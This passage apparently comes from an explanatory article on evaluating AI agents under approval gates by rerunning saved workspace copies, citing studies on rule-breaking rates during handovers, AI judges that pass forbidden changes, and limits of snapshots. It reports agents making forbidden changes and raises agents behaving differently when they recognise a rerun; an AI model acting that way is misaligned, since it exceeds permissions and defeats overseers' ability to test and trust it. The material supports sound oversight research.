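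The copy therefore has to match the state the agent had reached. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having one agent take over another's unfinished work. The second agent broke a rule in 11.5 per cent of these handovers. On the same tasks, it broke a rule in 17.8 per cent of runs that started from a clean workspace and in just under 12 per cent of those that started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. Trying a blocked command on a fresh test machine could be similarly misleading.

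A complete copy of an agent's environment includes both the files and the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring these environments, points out that restoring only the files leaves programs using data in memory about files that no longer exist. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the restored files matched the originals.

Someone must also judge how each rerun ended, and a model that reads the transcript may do this poorly. In Im's study, human reviewers confirmed 11 episodes with a forbidden change. The standard AI judge passed all 11, and a much stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened, but the way the study defined these episodes guaranteed that result. The rule missed 25 other episodes in which the agent made a required change with the wrong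 content or at the wrong time. AWS's check of tool calls could similarly miss a refund of the wrong amount.

### Where reruns stop

A saved copy covers only what is inside the sandbox. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares several systems for saving and restoring agents and concludes that even the broadest leave out external state and lasting effects. The retailer can't take back a bank transfer or unsend an email, so from that point on a rerun would have to simulate payments, emails and customers, with the same uncertainty about how real customers would react.

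Reruns therefore work best for actions whose effects stay within software that the organisation can copy, such as deleting records from a database or changing code. Reruns could provide many of the outcomes that are hardest to judge afterwards.

The experiments also tested only agents built on open models from one family, with 14 or 27 billion parameters, and none was trying to avoid oversight. The results don't cover an agent that would behave differently if it recognised a rerun. Every log came from a system that ran all proposals, and the reruns tested what happened when a gate refused some of them. To evaluate an agent without its approver, the retailer would have to do the opposite, starting from a log with human interventions and running the actions she refused. The method is the same, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test how accurate it is in that direction.
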